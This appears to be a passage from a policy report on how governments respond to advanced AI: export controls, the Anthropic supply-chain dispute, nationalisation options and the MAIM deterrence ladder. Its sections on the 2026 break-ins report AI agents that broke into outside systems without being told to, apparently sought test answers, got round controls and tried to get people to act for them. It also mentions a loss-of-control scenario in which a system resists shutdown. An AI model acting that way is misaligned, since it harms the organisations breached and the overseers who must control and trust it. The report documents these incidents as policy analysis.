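| Technology | What set off the response | Civilian value | Ease of control | Harshest measure | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima | None for bombs, high for reactors | Fairly easy: scarce material, large plants | Long prison terms; air strikes abroad | Yes |
| Strong encryption | Public-key cryptography, then the internet | Very high | Hard: anyone can copy it | Munitions controls backed by prison | Mostly gone by 2000 |
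| Early genetic engineering | Scientists' own warning | Very high | Fairly easy: few laboratories, public grants | Temporary halts; threat to grants | Relaxed within years |
| Biological weapons | Arms control, then terrorist attacks | None for weapons, high for research on the same germs | Hard: germs grow and occur in nature | Life imprisonment; part of the case for invading Iraq | The legal ban has |
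| Gain-of-function research | Bird flu experiments, then Covid-19 | Disputed | Fairly easy with public money, harder without | Funding bans; a ban in Florida | On and off |

Encryption is the closest match to AI. As with encryption, private companies sell AI to ordinary customers worldwide, foreign competitors are ready to take their business, and no disaster has yet turned the public against it. A government that tried to suppress AGI would face opposition from many of the people who defeated the encryption controls, who are now much richer.

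But Zimmermann needed only a computer, whereas a frontier developer needs chips whose export the United States already restricts. A model becomes easy to copy only after someone releases or steals its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The free-speech argument is also weaker for weights, because the judges in Bernstein's case relied on the fact that people read source code to understand an idea, and nobody reads weights that way.

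The dangers also differ, because encryption could help a murderer hide but couldn't kill anyone by itself. If AGI caused many deaths, the laws on biological weapons would be a more likely model, with registered laboratories, background checks and prison for anyone who worked outside the system. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) already groups AI with nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research, because the worst cases in each could quickly kill thousands of people. Those other fields remain legal under supervision.

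The law on biological weapons distinguishes peaceful purposes from hostile ones. Applying that distinction to AI would help against a sect like Aum, but not against a company that means well and loses control of its system. Gain-of-function research poses the same difficulty, and the US government has regulated it mainly through its power to withhold grants, which the largest AI companies don't depend on.

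## What have governments done about advanced AI so far?

Governments have been tougher on AI projects in rival countries than on those at home. The United States has spent more than four years trying to keep the best AI chips out of China. When AI agents from American laboratories broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, officials in several countries responded with inquiries, new spending, plans for regulation and a civil lawsuit.

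### American chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. It said that China used advanced computing to develop weapons of mass destruction and other military systems, speed up military planning and abuse human rights. Its stated reasons did not include AGI, and the rules came out nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

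Washington has changed the controls many times since then:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Covered the slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the first limits, and required licences for about forty more countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Added the fast memory that AI chips need, and restricted exports to 140 more organisations | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Set limits on chip sales to most of the world and controlled exports of the most advanced private models' weights | Tighter, but cancelled in May before companies had to comply |
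| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market | Tighter |
| August 2025 | Let Nvidia sell the H20 again if it gave the government 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200, with 25 per cent going to the government | Looser |

These rules are security controls, the second step on the five-step scale, but wilfully breaking US export law carries up to 20 years in prison, the usual maximum for supporting a listed terrorist group. In December 2025 federal prosecutors announced cases over a smuggling network that they said had shipped, or tried to ship, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The crime, however, is exporting a chip without a licence, so a Chinese engineer who trains a model on chips his company bought legally has broken no American law.

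The recent loosening suggests that the White House doesn't see Chinese AI as an intolerable danger. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which is a reasonable strategy against a competitor but would be a strange one against a state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

China responded with its own controls. In May 2023 it told operators of important infrastructure to stop buying memory chips from the American company Micron. That summer it began to require licences for exporting gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and chipmaking equipment, then suspended most of them for a year after President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. It also discouraged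 its own companies from buying the H20. These measures also belong on the second step. Both governments have used their controls in negotiations and given some of them up in exchange for commercial concessions.

### How Chinese leaders describe the risk

Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. At home, China regulates AI mostly as an ordinary product. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessment covers politically forbidden content along with other harms.

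The clearest recent exchange with an American developer began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He predicted that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet unless researchers agreed to slow down. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

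China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded to the essay on the Monday, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance and that all parties should work together (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The state-run newspaper Global Times also dismissed the essay. Xi has called for a global framework for governing AI and has presented China as a pioneer of openly shared models. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, recently urged faster work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks".

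Nathan Sears's distinction between protecting humanity and protecting the nation helps to explain the reply. Amodei's essay argued for both. He accepted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, but asked the US government to hold China back in the meantime. The Foreign Ministry had little reason to welcome a call for cooperation that came with a call to hold China back. An intelligence chief's interest in AI risk shows that Chinese officials treat it as a security matter, but he proposed a system of prevention and management that could apply equally to floods or financial fraud.

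Trump and Xi planned to meet on 24 September and were expected to discuss AI governance. Kahn (2026) noted in Fortune that Beijing had set out its demands on AI before the meeting. The day after Amodei's essay, Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### The break-ins of 2026

By then officials had real incidents to react to. In June an OpenAI agent got into systems at Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health scheme, including a portal for Medicare statistics. It also reached three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until mid-September, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), from the incident-tracking site Bot Mutiny,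 cites the Guardian's reporting that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers when they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. They used stolen passwords or keys and a previously unknown software flaw to get in, and apparently went looking for the test answers. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the court filing described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cited a Reuters report that the company had not noticed the attack for a week.

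These incidents are a fairly mild test of how governments react once a danger is visible. Nobody died, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no sign that the Medicare agent had obtained anyone's personal details. The incidents were alarming because agents had attacked strangers' computers without being told to. Bengio's loss-of-control scenario begins in a similar way, and the system then learns to survive attempts to turn it off.

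### Britain calls it a security risk

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, gave Parliament the government's view in a written statement on 7 September 2026, *Artificial intelligence update* (HCWS314). He described AI agents that had got round technical controls, reached real systems, coordinated in their hundreds and, in some cases, tried to get people to act for them. The incidents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. He wrote that AI advancing faster than the techniques for controlling it could pose "a significant risk to public safety and national security".

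He also gave reasons for calm. All the incidents had happened during testing or development. Some testers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, set impossible tasks or misconfigured the environment. Some models had been told they were in a simulation and continued to act as if they were after they reached the real internet. Existing good practice and proper monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented every case.

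The measures he announced or listed were these:

- £115 million from the defence investment plan for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents.
- £210 million to improve the cyber security of public services, and £90 million over three years for the wider economy.
- Guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre on using AI agents safely, and a longer-term project for national cyber defence called Cyber Shield.
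- A bill requiring essential services such as hospitals, energy and transport to manage cyber threats better.

Hardly any of this restricts AI developers, and the response barely reaches the first step on the five-step scale. Narayan himself says the failure occurred in the laboratories and test environments, and that the organisations the agents broke into had met their countries' cyber security standards. Yet most of the money goes to protecting possible victims, partly because most frontier developers are American and a British minister can strengthen British hospitals more easily than supervise a test in California.

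Before the break-ins became known, an MP asked a minister whether voluntary commitments were enough, given warnings that AI might be as dangerous as nuclear or biological threats. The minister answered that regulations already applied to AI "at the point of use", according to a transcript published by Westminster Brief. That answer looks weaker now, because an agent that breaks out during a test does damage before anybody has bought or used the product.

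On 23 September, Narayan wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that Narayan called frontier AI "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power" in a speech on 12 October.

But he resisted a law. At the Labour Party's conference he said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) put this to John Buyers, an AI lawyer, who said the minister was overstating the law. Copyright owners can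 sue a developer that trains on their material without a licence, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law. They include the lack of legal powers to access models, control training and internal use, require incident reports and stop a dangerous project. A government would need at least the last of these powers to treat an AGI project as an emergency. Narayan had no power over a model comparable to the Home Secretary's power to ban a protest group by order.

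British ministers also want the technology for themselves. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the government was putting £1.6 billion into British AI companies and hardware. The minister also said that the AI Security Institute had tested two of Anthropic's strongest models before their release. The government would find it hard to get that kind of access from companies it treated as suspects.

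### Australia considers a new crime

Australia went further. Albanese called the Medicare incident "completely unacceptable" and said he had told Altman so. In September his government raised the possibility of a law enforcement response and new AI laws from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). The government also ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November.

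Australian ministers promised a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke mandatory safety and security rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Parliament would consider the legislation in 2027.

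Under one recommendation, officials will consider criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of regulation and a separate offence of failing to prevent harm. The offence would apply when a company develops a model that does something harmful and has not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs, said nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Hacking offences are usually aimed at people who intended to get into a system, but no person intended the access to Medicare.

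OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the June incident, according to Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, although several Australian AI experts wanted a prosecution. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the company had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argued that fines would not work on such rich companies and that the people in charge should be criminally liable.

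A failure-to-prevent offence would come close to the third step of the scale, since it would make some conduct by AI developers a crime. But building AGI would still be legal. Prosecutors would have to show that the company had been careless and that its model had caused harm, whereas counter-terrorism law lets them act before any harm occurs.

The government at first published only the review's recommendations, but later released the full review. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found OpenAI's disclosure too slow and its method inadequate, but described the company's later engagement as constructive. It called for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". It also recommended that Australia arrange staff exchanges with frontier developers and encourage them to do more research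 and training in the country. That would give the government more influence over the companies and earlier warning of trouble. PM&C points out that the developers know the most about what their models can do.

Albanese promised to make AI breach reporting mandatory (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026), although the review only asked the government to "consider" doing so. Even though an AI agent had entered its own systems, the government took five months to get from the incident to a plan, partly because OpenAI took so long to report the breach.

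### California sues and Washington declines to slow down

In the United States, the states acted first. By early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, had told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the Hugging Face break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday joined the group, his office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Both he and Bird are Republicans.

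California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and deceived the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

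The suit rests on two old kinds of law. One is California's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which carries a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation. The other is public nuisance, a claim against someone who interferes with rights the whole community shares, which lawyers have used against polluters and opioid makers. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

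If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI bodies being sued, the penalties would total only $400,000, but they could be far higher if it counted every customer OpenAI had misled. A court order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more, because a judge could then supervise how the company tests its models. This is still ordinary regulation, enforced through the courts, and nobody at OpenAI risks prison. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major laboratory had found, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

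In Congress, the House Homeland Security Democrats wrote to Altman on 31 July. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, later told OpenAI that its reply to his questions was "insufficient" because the company had not released the agents' logs. Democrats were in the minority and could not compel an answer. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a letter in which safety researchers and policy groups asked the administration to open an independent investigation.

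Trump's remark about winning came about eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and it fits his record since returning to office. On his first day back, he revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. His administration has used security powers against an AI company, when the Pentagon listed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, but that dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models.

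### Proposals to slow down

Many of the people building the models wanted governments to do more. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI research done by AI. In September, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

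In November, Amodei turned his call into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A law would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. To slow the cycle of AI improving AI, a company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

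Most of Amodei's plan is ordinary regulation, though a power to stop training would go beyond anything the British government had. He opposes a general pause, so his plan is much milder than the bills in Congress to ban superintelligence.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to an Axios report in December. He meant that big companies were trying to shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. That worry is fair for outside testing and resident evaluators, which Anthropic can afford more easily than a start-up can. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would mostly delay whichever company was in front. His objection also matters because he advises the president. In securitisation terms, industry leaders had told the government that their own technology was dangerous, and Sacks had answered that they were after commercial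 advantage.

Some governments have tried to agree on rules. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

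Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He can't compel them to do it, but the Security Council can, as it did with Resolution 1373. That resolution passed just after the September 2001 attacks had killed thousands of people, however, and all five permanent members wanted it. The United States and China are two of those members, and either could veto a binding measure on AI.

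### Blacklists and terrorism charges

None of the measures described so far rests on terrorism law, and Narayan's statement does not mention terrorism.

The US Commerce Department's Entity List resembles a terrorist listing. Foreign organisations on it cannot receive American technology without a licence. In January 2025 the department added Zhipu, a Chinese developer of large AI models, saying that Zhipu's AI research was helping to modernise China's armed forces.

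The consequences for Zhipu were much lighter than those of a terrorist designation. An Entity List entry does not freeze a company's money or expose everyone who helps it to a charge of material support. Zhipu kept releasing models, and a year later it sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

American prosecutors have used terrorism law in a case where an attacker consulted AI. In May 2025 a man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Investigators said he had asked an AI chatbot about explosives. Prosecutors charged another man with providing material support to terrorists, saying he had sent the bomber ammonium nitrate. They did not charge the chatbot's developer.

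## Would a government use security powers against its own AI companies?

The US government has already used a security power against one of its own AI companies. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label is an official finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the use of the supplier's products in government work. Officials objected to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its AI for everything the law allows. None objected to the company building powerful AI.

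### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company had passed 18 months of vetting for top secret work, and in July 2025 it won a defence agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets by itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the defence department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

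In the autumn of 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to operate weapons on its own and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, complained that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. A commander would understandably not want to make that call in the middle of an operation.

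On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". If he refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. It is less clear whether the Act can make a company sell something on terms it has never offered. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February.

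The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the military six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. The threat of prosecution was for withdrawing the AI too abruptly, not for building it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

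Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here."

### What the designation does and does not do

Hegseth's announcement went much further than the law. The formal designations rest on two statutes about government purchasing, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41.

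| | Trump's and Hegseth's posts, 27 February | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence work | Ends all use of Claude within six months | Excludes Anthropic from national security systems, as contractor or subcontractor | Excludes Claude from the department's information systems, including through subcontractors |
| Other federal agencies | Must stop using Claude | Not covered | Not covered |
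| Defence contractors' other business with Anthropic | Banned | Not covered | Not covered |
| Position in late November 2026 | California court ruled against it | California court ruled against it | Appeals court upheld it |

Government lawyers told the California court that defence contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on a law firm's website, contractors could even use an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a national security system under the section 3252 designation.

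Neither designation stops Anthropic from training models or selling them to the public, freezes its money, or makes it a crime to work there. Both are at the second step of the five-step scale, well short of a terrorist listing.

It can still do a lot of damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

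### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges to section 4713 designations go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the two posts and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. It did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war to spare one company a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

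On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no proper chance to respond before acting. The only official justification was a four-page memo that Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote one working day after Hegseth's announcement. The department's own rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary.

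The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and the government stopped defending the claim. Its lawyers argued instead that a future version might contain hidden sabotage, although the department tests each new version and decides whether to install it. They also conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to ban contractors from other dealings with the company. Meanwhile, the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

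Lin compared Anthropic's treatment with that of suspected terrorists. In cases about foreign groups, appeals judges had held that the government must normally warn a group and show it the unclassified evidence before listing it as a terrorist organization. The government can skip these steps if it shows urgency, for example because the group might move its money before officials can freeze it. The department had given Anthropic, an American company, less of this protection, and Lin found no such urgency and no principled reason for the difference.

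The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure that Claude would perform when needed. In the majority's view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

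Differences between the two statutes help explain the split. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person". Even so, Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The wording explains the courts' disagreement about motive less easily. Lin has the better evidence on motive, since Hegseth's own announcement attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The appeals majority is more persuasive in holding that an army needn't rely on software that may refuse an order. But Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier. The department could have done so through ordinary purchasing rules, without calling Anthropic a security threat.

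On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was likely. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

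### Thompson's argument: submit or be broken

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, thought the dispute was about something much bigger than a contract. He set out his reasons in March 2026 in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Law restrains only those whom somebody can force to obey it, so in the end power decides.
2. Some weapons are powerful enough to limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but it can't bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
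3. AI may become as powerful as nuclear weapons. Amodei himself had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
4. A company that controls such AI, and insists on deciding how the government may use it, is building a power base that could rival the US military.
5. No government will tolerate that.

Thompson concludes that the government will destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about how its AI is used to Congress and the president. He does not want Anthropic destroyed, and he notes that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings seems to go beyond the law.

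Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who has spent years calling for more government oversight of AI, replied that Thompson slides from predicting what powerful people will do to telling everyone else to accept it. He also doubted that Thompson had identified the government's motive. Officials who feared a private nuclear arsenal would have looked at the whole industry, worried about China stealing the designs, asked Congress for new powers, and tried to keep AI researchers on their side. Instead, the government punished one company and signed contracts with its competitors. This account of the dispute is convincing, but Thompson could still be right about a later one. Wiblin more or less agrees that AI's potential power could justify government intervention.

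Thompson's first premise comes from international politics, where no police force can arrest a state, but inside the United States a company can take the defence secretary to court. When Wiblin recorded his reply on 25 March, he expected Anthropic to win a temporary order, and it did the next day. The later appeals ruling shows that a determined government can also find a law that serves its purpose. Courts have so far limited how the government may treat Anthropic, but they haven't stopped the military from excluding it.

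The argument also assumes AI much more powerful than what exists today. Thompson agrees that current models are "obviously not yet so powerful" that they rival the US military. Anthropic is also far from being an independent power. It rents its computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all military contractors, and it cannot switch off the copies of Claude that the military already has. But the models that would matter most are the ones a company keeps to itself, and the court record on installed copies provides little evidence about those.

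The nuclear comparison is also weak because Anthropic had competitors. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the evening of Hegseth's post. North Korea can deter the United States because nobody else can take its bombs away, but an AI company can't deny the government much as long as others sell similar models. The comparison would be much stronger if one company gained a decisive strategic advantage.

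Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, made a gentler argument for the same conclusion. He thinks elected leaders, not company executives, should regulate the military, because even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian. Wiblin accepts this as a reason for the government to find a supplier that is easier to work with, but he sees nothing democratic in forcing a company to work on something it opposes. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies' limits on military use as to oppose them.

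### Other ways to take control

A government that wants more say over a frontier developer has gentler options than a blacklist and more drastic ones.

The cheapest way for a government to get a company's model is a contract. The company keeps paying for the research, and competition between suppliers keeps the terms reasonable. But the company can refuse, as Anthropic did, and a customer has little influence over what the company trains next.

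Officials could also work inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and Amodei's November 2026 plan would put evaluators inside AI laboratories. This would give a government early warning of a dangerous model or a sudden increase in ability, but not the power to direct the work. Inspectors who rely on a company's engineers for explanations may also come to share the company's views.

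A state-led project would go further. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. Despite the name, the proposal was closer to ordinary defence contracting than to secret government laboratories. Congress would fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act, so that factories filled those orders first. Earlier that year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that a government AGI project would begin by 2027 or 2028, probably as a partnership with the companies.

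President Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025. However, the programme aims to speed up scientific research with AI at the Department of Energy's laboratories, not to build AGI.

Nationalisation is the most drastic option. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law that let him do so in wartime, and the government returned them in 1920. President Truman tried to seize the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court stopped him because no law authorised it. A president who wanted to take over an AI company would therefore probably need authority from Congress, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners fairly. Investors valued OpenAI alone at $500 billion in October 2025.

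Britain's Parliament can give ministers power over a company within a day. On a Saturday in April 2025, it passed a law that let them direct the running of a Chinese-owned steelworks. Managers who disobeyed could face prison.

The Chinese government can force a company to obey without owning it. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators. Days later the authorities stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from selling shares in what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. Ant had to reorganise, and Ma gave up control of it in 2023. The company survived and its technology stayed in use. This is close to the outcome Thompson expects when a government is strong enough to enforce its demands.

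### Why absorb a company instead of outlawing it?

If a state wants AGI, banning its development at home would defeat that goal and leave foreign rivals ahead. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, perhaps $35 billion in today's money, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single private funding round in 2025. A government that works with AI companies gets research on that scale without paying for all of it.

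The government also needs the researchers, because seizing a data centre would not give it what they know. They may resign or do poor work if they feel coerced, which is a reason to prefer contracts to a takeover, and a takeover to prison sentences. The dispute with Anthropic fits this pattern. Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and even as he cut the company off, he ordered it to keep serving the military for up to six months.

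That preference would weaken if officials came to believe that nobody could control the system. Nationalising a company does not help if its model would escape from a government laboratory just as easily. It might make things worse, because secrecy would keep outside experts from spotting the danger, and a state monopoly would help any leader who wanted to use AI for a coup. A serious accident could convince officials that the system is uncontrollable more quickly than an argument could. A credible agreement with rivals could also weaken the preference, since a country gives up much less by banning the work if its competitors stop too.

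A government also could not absorb some builders. A secret group that means to use AGI against the state will not sign a contract with it, and the state would want to arrest the group's members, though it might still keep their model.

A government that absorbs one AI company could go on to outlaw others. Once a state has its own AGI project, a private competitor could leak its methods, hire away its staff or publicly release a similar model. The government could then give itself a legal monopoly, as the US did with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and imprison people for building AGI privately.

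## Would a state sabotage or attack a rival's AGI project?

A government can hire, inspect or take over an AI company on its own territory, but not one in a rival state. If export controls fail to stop a rival's project, the government has to live with it, catch up with it or damage it. As of December 2026, the harshest steps governments had openly taken against a rival's AI work were trade controls and blacklists. Some analysts expect governments to go much further as AGI gets closer.

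### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument that states would attack comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI. They argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid to dominate the world through AI, and that the threat of sabotage can deter such bids. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

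*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, predicts that powerful states would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. If the United States were about to build superintelligence and Russia were far behind, for example, Russia would be in danger if the Americans used the system against it or lost control of it. An American promise to use the system peacefully would not reassure Russia.

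A pre-emptive attack is the use of force against an attack believed to be imminent. A state that wrecks a rival's training run because of what the finished model might do in two years is making a preventive attack, like Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, since it is a stretch to call such a distant threat imminent.

*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out a ladder of measures, from the mildest to the most extreme:

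- Espionage: spies find out how far the rival has got and what they could damage.
- Covert sabotage: an insider tampers with a model or its training data, or hackers quietly make the training go badly.
- Open cyberattack: hackers shut down a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
- Physical attack: missiles or bombs destroy data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this would probably be unnecessary.
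- Wider hostilities: the attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

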